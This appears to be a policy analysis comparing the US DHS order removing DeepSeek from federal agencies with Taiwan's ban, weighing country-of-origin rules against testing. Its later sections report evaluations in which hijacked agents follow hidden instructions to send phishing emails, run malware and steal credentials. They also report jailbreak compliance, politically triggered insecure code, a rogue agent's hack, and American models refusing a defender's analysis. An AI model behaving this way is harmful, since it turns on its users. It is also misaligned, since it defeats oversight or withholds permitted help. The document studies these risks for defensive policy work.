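The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act grew out of the department's 2017 directive barring agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that identifies risky suppliers. The council can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying a product, and removal, which makes them replace what they already have. It must notify any company it recommends against. The company then has 30 days to respond and can challenge a resulting order in a federal appeals court. Taiwan's review regulations, by contrast, let the digital ministry skip the assessment for a mainland Chinese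 brand.

The US government had made little public use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public order under it on 15 September 2025, against the software company Acronis AG, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the DeepSeek order, number 2026-01, which has an original release date of 24 July 2026. DHS filed it for public inspection on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the next day. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) and The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) take the July date from the signed order.

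The order applies to federal civilian executive agencies, except for their national security systems and compartmented intelligence systems. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove from their systems all DeepSeek and affiliate products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect when the order was issued. Mullin encouraged but did not require agencies to monitor network traffic, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity until removal is complete.

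An agency can request an exception in writing if it has a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or to the national interest, and must describe any alternative safeguards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides. Bot Mutiny quotes the deadline as within 60 days of the order's issuance, while Johnson describes a request made 60 days in advance. If the quoted wording governs and the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before publication. In that case, an agency that received the order in July had time to apply, but a supplier that first read of it in October was too late to ask its government customer to do so.

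#### The threats and the evidence

Like Taiwan's ministry, Mullin started with the flow of data to China, but he also explained the Chinese state's legal power to access it there. He wrote that accounts on the hosted service collect personal information and may let DeepSeek track users by their devices. He added that prompts from officials or vendors may send sensitive data to China, where, alone or combined with public information, it "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". Johnson notes that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to American models.

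All of this concerns the hosted service. Mullin gave one reason that could also apply to a copy on an agency's own server: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Bot Mutiny reports that the order cites research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app to support its security claims, and that its footnotes include a NowSecure analysis, a House committee report and DeepSeek's privacy policy. Flaws in the app are a good reason not to install it, but they aren't evidence of malware in the model's weights, which an agency can run without the app.

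*DeepSeek Order* (2026), an audit by the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, found that the DHS document never uses the word "weights" and doesn't cite the two evaluations of DeepSeek's models by the US government's own National Institute of Standards and Technology. If that reading is correct, DHS relied on evidence about an app and passed over public evidence about the models themselves.

Judging only by the published reasons, the order is precautionary, as Taiwan's was. Mullin described what transfers may expose and what China could do with the data, but the accounts of his order report no case of Chinese intelligence obtaining an American official's prompts through DeepSeek. DHS referred to "affiliated evidence" behind the council's recommendation, which may be stronger than the evidence in the footnotes.

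#### Products that other companies make

The clause on third-party products is the hardest to apply. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes a press report that raises the question of whether "developed using" means a product that calls a DeepSeek model while it runs, or any program whose code was written with DeepSeek's help. For example, an accounting package written partly with DeepSeek in 2025 might contain no AI at all. On the wide reading, an agency must remove it even though it sends nothing to DeepSeek, and the vendor may not know which of its programmers used DeepSeek. On the narrow reading, the package can stay, and the clause covers chatbots and assistants that depend on DeepSeek for their answers.

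The same report raised the problem of gateways, services such as OpenRouter that send each request to whichever model seems to suit it best. An agency could use DeepSeek through a gateway without choosing to. A strict rule is of practical use here because it gives the agency a reason to restrict which models the gateway may select. But the order's main arguments concern servers in China, and a gateway may send the request to a copy hosted elsewhere. The Dispute Index also notes that the order's scope is broader than the discussion of hosted services. Whether a rule should cover derived products at all depends on the risks of the model itself, about which DHS offered little argument.

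### China's reply and the effect on private firms

On 20 October, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about the order. According to The Dispute Index, she said that China objects to overstretching national security and politicizing technology and trade, and that it would safeguard its companies' lawful rights. The commerce ministry went further the same day. It called the measure discriminatory, accused Washington of disregarding a consensus between the two heads of state, and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm, according to Zhang (2026) in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Neither reply, as reported, addressed the claim that Chinese agencies can demand data from DeepSeek.

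American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of "distilling" their models, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). On 8 September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of doing so on a vast scale. Mullin's DHS order could not have cited their advisory because it was already six weeks old. The commercial dispute may have made officials less inclined to give DeepSeek the benefit of the doubt, but distillation has little bearing on whether an agency's data is safe.

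Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, but the order can affect them through their customers. Under the Acronis order, contractors with new or modified contracts may not supply the excluded products to the covered agencies. A software company that sells to both government and private buyers may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek than to maintain two versions. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge, which gives cautious vendors another reason to avoid them.

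Experts cited in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected the effects to reach software firms and cloud providers. In Chinese state media, experts cited by Zhang predicted more expensive AI and less innovation in America, but little damage to Chinese models' global reach. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), published in Beijing Review, argued that American start-ups were bearing the cost. Some start-ups could plausibly lose a cheap option. But these forecasts were made within two weeks of publication, and Beijing has an interest in presenting the ban as self-defeating.

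In June 2026 the US government declined to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other entities considered security risks to its trade blacklists, according to Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post that relies on unnamed sources. The best known of these lists, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts what American companies may export to a firm. Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but would not have stopped civil servants from opening its app. The July order restricts civil servants' use of the app but not exports to the company, so the two decisions are compatible.

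### How Taiwan's measure compares

Taiwan banned DeepSeek from its agencies four days before Australia acted and almost eighteen months before DHS signed its order. The US Navy and Italy's Garante had acted earlier. Taiwan's ban was one of the earliest measures compared here to cover a whole public sector, including local government and public schools. The US order does not bind states, cities or school districts.

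Taiwan's rule also covers more companies. DHS named only DeepSeek and left out Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose open models have also worried American officials, while Taiwan's digital ministry treats all AI applications developed in China as prohibited for agencies. The American clause is broader on third-party products. Taiwan's agencies may not have to remove a Taiwanese program containing DeepSeek's weights until it has had a full review, while the American clause covers such a program on either reading if it uses the model to produce its answers.

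Taiwan did less about private use of DeepSeek than Italy or Berlin, whose regulators could act because the company had failed to show that it handled data lawfully.

There is little evidence that governments copied one another. The US Navy, India's finance ministry, Italy, Taiwan and Texas all acted within eight days in late January 2025, when R1 was widely in the news, and each used powers it already had. Later authorities drew on some of the same material, with Virginia's governor and DHS both citing published studies of DeepSeek's security flaws. None of the DHS footnote sources that Bot Mutiny names is a foreign government's ban. In November 2025 a Taiwanese legislator did point to bans abroad, but Taiwan's own agency ban was almost ten months old by then. Governments may have influenced one another in private, since Taiwan's 2019 principles direct the ministry to weigh intelligence shared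 by other countries, and such exchanges would not appear in the published orders.

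## Should restrictions depend on an AI model's country of origin?

A government can restrict an AI product because of its maker's country or because of measured properties, such as where it sends data or how it behaves. Origin is a sound basis for restricting a hosted service, because the operator's location largely determines which state can demand the data. It is a weaker basis for restricting open weights that an agency runs offline. Tests of such weights suggest that some security faults vary widely between Chinese developers, although models from more than one developer repeat Communist Party positions when answering in Chinese.

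Taiwan's law combines rules based on risk with rules based on origin. The review regulations call for a risk assessment, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs can skip it for mainland brands. On its form for reporting suspect products, dated 30 March 2026, the ministry asks agencies for the maker's nationality, with separate boxes for Taiwan, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and other countries. It also asks where the product stores personal data and invites agencies to attach tests of its network traffic. If an agency ticks the mainland box, the ministry may decide without looking at the tests.

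### Whether the law should name China

The choice between these approaches caused a public disagreement in August 2023, after the ministry drafted amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act. The draft barred government offices from using devices or software deemed a security risk, and from hiring contractors or venues that used them. Lee Chung-hsien, an electronics engineering professor at National Cheng Kung University, wrote on Facebook that the draft should expressly ban hardware and software from China. According to the Taipei Times, Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, replied through an intermediary that the ministry already forbade officials to use any technology under Beijing's control, regardless of its listed country of origin.

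Lee objected that regulators have to rank threats because no system is perfectly secure, and that they cannot direct resources at a threat they refuse to name. He thought the draft's vague terms might confuse the officials who had to apply them. He also dismissed fears of a backlash from Beijing, since the law would cover only government offices and key infrastructure.

Tang and Lee both wanted Chinese technology out of government, but their criteria give different results when a company's nationality is unclear. Tang's criterion was control, which would cover a Chinese-run company registered abroad, though officials would have to investigate its ownership. Lee's was origin, which is easier to check but also to disguise. Taiwan adopted part of each position. The Act names no country, as Tang preferred, while the regulations single out mainland brands, which gives Lee much of what he wanted.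 But the regulations define those brands by where the company is registered, which may be a poor guide to who controls it.

### The American Chamber of Commerce's objections

The Ministry of Digital Affairs opened the draft review regulations to comment from 17 to 24 November 2025. It received two submissions, one from a member of the public and one from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan.

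The Chamber complained that the criteria were unclear and asked for examples of what would and would not make a product suspect. The ministry replied that Article 4 already set out standards, and cited mainland brands as a case it could decide quickly. It said complicated cases needed the judgement of several agencies, but that it would consider adding detail. The reply is clear for a Chinese company but tells an American supplier almost nothing about what could make its own product harmful.

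The Chamber also wanted suppliers to receive notice of a review, time to respond in writing and, where necessary, a chance to attend the meeting. It asked the ministry to publish the result or notify those affected, so that they could appeal. The ministry replied that the rules were internal to government and did not restrict private companies, and that anyone entitled to a remedy could use the ordinary laws on administrative appeals and litigation. Those laws are little help to a supplier that is never told about the finding.

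Hearings matter most under a test-based rule, because a test may have used an outdated version of the model or the wrong settings, and the supplier is well placed to point this out. Under an origin-based rule, officials can establish that a company is registered in Hangzhou without asking it.

The Chamber asked for at least 60 days of consultation and a grace period of six months to a year. The ministry refused both, mainly because the regulations consolidated instructions that agencies had followed for years. It was more accommodating about trade secrets and promised adjustments. On that issue, the Chamber had itself proposed an origin-based rule, under which large cloud providers that were not Chinese brands could submit outside audits instead of listing the components of their own software.

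### Arguments for an origin rule

An origin rule is quick and easy to apply. Looking up a company's registration takes minutes, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs, in the notes to its reporting form, allows 30 working days for a review, and longer if the evidence is incomplete or the case is complex. The notes also limit reviews to products that agencies have already downloaded, installed or used, and exclude those they are still buying. Under the current procedure, a rule based only on testing would therefore take effect only after an agency had been exposed to the product.

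The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a broader case in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published on 20 November. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models, and obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere. They argued that a business that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of its developers, who increasingly "answer to Beijing". They drew a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

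The committees consider AI models harder to remove than Huawei's equipment, because a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. This is a good reason to act early, but it also weakens the claim that origin is easy to check, since an agency cannot tell where a model came from if it cannot identify the model inside a product.

Another argument is that the maker can change a product after it has passed a test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, ran a Chinese model on its own servers. It warned that tests run through the developer's programming interface might give different results, especially on security. This is a strong reason to judge a hosted service by its operator, but it doesn't apply to downloaded weights, which stay the same until the agency replaces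 them. The risk that Beijing cuts off supply doesn't apply to them either. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, but Beijing cannot recall a file that an agency already has.

The argument for origin rules that still applies to local copies is that a model may have hidden behaviour. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so testers mostly learn how a model behaves by giving it prompts and examining the output. They can therefore miss a fault that appears only with unusual prompts. The House Homeland Security Committee drew on this limitation when it found that Chinese models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A rule based on origin avoids the problem because it does not depend on testing.

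### Arguments against an origin rule

A model's country of origin is a rough guide to the faults that worry governments. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, argued that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. One of his examples was Grok, the American model made by Elon Musk's company, which had produced claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The bias in that example is easy to spot, but Uren was concerned that users cannot tell which less obvious answers the owner's interests have affected.

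An origin rule also misses risky products from other countries. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* reports that Acronis, the first company the US government publicly excluded under its supply-chain law, is based in Switzerland. The law applies to individual companies, so the government could exclude Acronis without judging Swiss software in general. Taiwan could exclude such a company through its ordinary review, but not through its shortcut for mainland Chinese brands.

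A model run locally sends no data to China, which is the basis for the Czech exemption. Its origin then matters only because it may affect how the model behaves, which an agency can test.

Finally, restricting models by country of origin means giving up cheap, capable open models. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The House committees, which want less reliance on Chinese models, conceded that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance businesses demand.

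How much DeepSeek saves depends on the comparison. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, CAISI had found that an American model matched DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average. An office that uses AI mainly to draft letters would lose little by choosing an American model.

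A security team may lose more from a ban on Chinese models. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts open models, was investigating a hack by a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology. Leading American models declined to analyse the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The permissiveness that helped the defenders would also help attackers, and CAISI had just listed among GLM-5.2's weaknesses that it would develop software exploits.

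### What tests of the models have found

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The testers ran the weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so an agency's offline copy would also have the faults they found.

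In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

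CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to be careful about what others have inferred from the measurements, though not to reject the measurements themselves. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that said the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although CAISI had tested the models of only one Chinese company.

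CAISI's later work shows why that inference was too quick. In July 2026, it reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which was founded in Beijing. The testers had 31 such attacks and used the most effective one for each model and situation. Against automated attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, though less well than the closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak.

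Some of the gap between Chinese and American models probably comes from the difference between open-weight and closed models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' additional filters on and the Chinese models without any, because an organisation that hosts the weights itself would have none by default. Open-weight models are generally more vulnerable to manipulation, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore seems to depend more on a developer's safety work and how an agency deploys the model than on the developer's country.

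Censorship is more closely tied to a model's country of origin. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluation in English would have missed most of the problem, which matters in Taiwan because its civil servants work mainly in Chinese.

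In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cyber security company CrowdStrike tested whether political details in a prompt affect the security of the code a model writes. Its researchers gave the full R1 model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. Each model tested received 30,250 prompts, covering 121 variations of each task, each repeated five times. Another language model scored the code for security flaws, and a human check of 85 responses found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

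When the prompt contained no political details, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. Uren gives 16% for one of the Western open models, so R1's baseline was competitive. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always fulfilled them.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to sabotage code. It tentatively suggested that training the model to follow the party line, as Chinese law requires, had also taught it to associate certain groups with bad behaviour. If that is right, other Chinese models could have the same fault, but CrowdStrike gave no figures for any other Chinese developer. Uren suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking result, and noted that readers could only guess the rate for prompts that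 mentioned Taiwan. CrowdStrike had tested the phrase "based in Taiwan" but did not report the rate.

### Three hard cases

A Taiwanese agency might want to use any of three hypothetical products. A company in Taipei fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights, training them further on its own data, and sells the result under its own name. An American cloud company serves the unmodified weights from its own data centres. A firm with Chinese founders, registered in Singapore, trains its own model without using DeepSeek's.

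| Product | Taiwan's registration test | US order, if applied to the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei company's fine-tuned model | Not a mainland brand, so the ordinary review applies | Prohibited as a third-party product |
| DeepSeek weights on an American cloud | Unclear, as the weights have a mainland maker and the service does not | Prohibited |
| Singapore firm's own model | Not a mainland brand unless the firm is a disguised mainland one | Not covered unless the firm is a DeepSeek affiliate |

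The rules differ most on the Taipei company, because the Ministry of Digital Affairs disregards mainland components when deciding what counts as a mainland brand, while the US order covers third-party products developed with DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's study gives some support to the American approach. It included a smaller model, made by training a Llama model from the American company Meta on R1's responses, which often showed even stronger political bias than R1. So a product can inherit a fault without containing DeepSeek's original weights. But further training may also reduce a fault, and only testing the finished product would show whether it had.

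Taiwan's definition does not settle whether the product is the American cloud service or the model it runs. The ministry must conduct an ordinary review if it treats the service as the product, but it can use the shortcut if it treats the model as the product. In either case, little data flows to China, which was the ministry's main concern in imposing the ban. The US order avoids this ambiguity and prohibits the service regardless of where the data goes.

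Neither rule automatically excludes the Singapore firm, even if its engineers work in Shanghai and Chinese officials could pressure them. Taiwan's notes cover a mainland company that passes itself off as foreign, but a company genuinely registered in Singapore arguably does not. Tang's criterion of control would suit this case better. To apply it, the ministry would need to know who owns the firm and where its staff and servers are, but the ministry's reporting form has no field for owners or staff.

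Origin is even harder to define when companies train models on one another's output. In their September advisory on this practice, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that DeepSeek had used material extracted from American models to train R1 and V3. If a model's nationality depended on the models it was derived from, R1 would be partly American. A rule about derived products therefore needs to specify which inherited properties it is meant to keep out.

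### Options between a ban and free use

Taiwan could keep the country-of-origin rule for hosted services but let agencies run Chinese models offline after testing. Under the present exception, agencies could not use a Chinese model that passed every test if an American one could do the job. Taiwan could replace the requirement that no alternative exist with a requirement that the model pass testing, and keep the existing limits on who may use the product and where.

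The test would have to resemble the intended use. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. For a Taiwanese ministry, this means testing with prompts in Chinese that mention Taiwan and government work. Approval should cover one fixed version of the weights, and any replacement should need a new test.

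Approval could also depend on the task. Hidden behaviour can do only limited harm when an isolated model summarises documents and an official checks the summaries against the originals. If the same model writes code for a public website, any flaw in that code ends up outside the isolated machine. A ministry could reasonably approve the first use and refuse the second, because it is so hard to prove that a model has no hidden faults.

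Faster government testing would reduce the speed advantage of origin rules. In its 2026 report *Red Lines*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a security assessment covering jailbreaks and agent hijacking within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a Chinese digest on the website Huxiu. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, so three days would probably allow only a first screening. Taiwan could use such a screening to decide which models deserve a full test and keep the others off government machines in the meantime.
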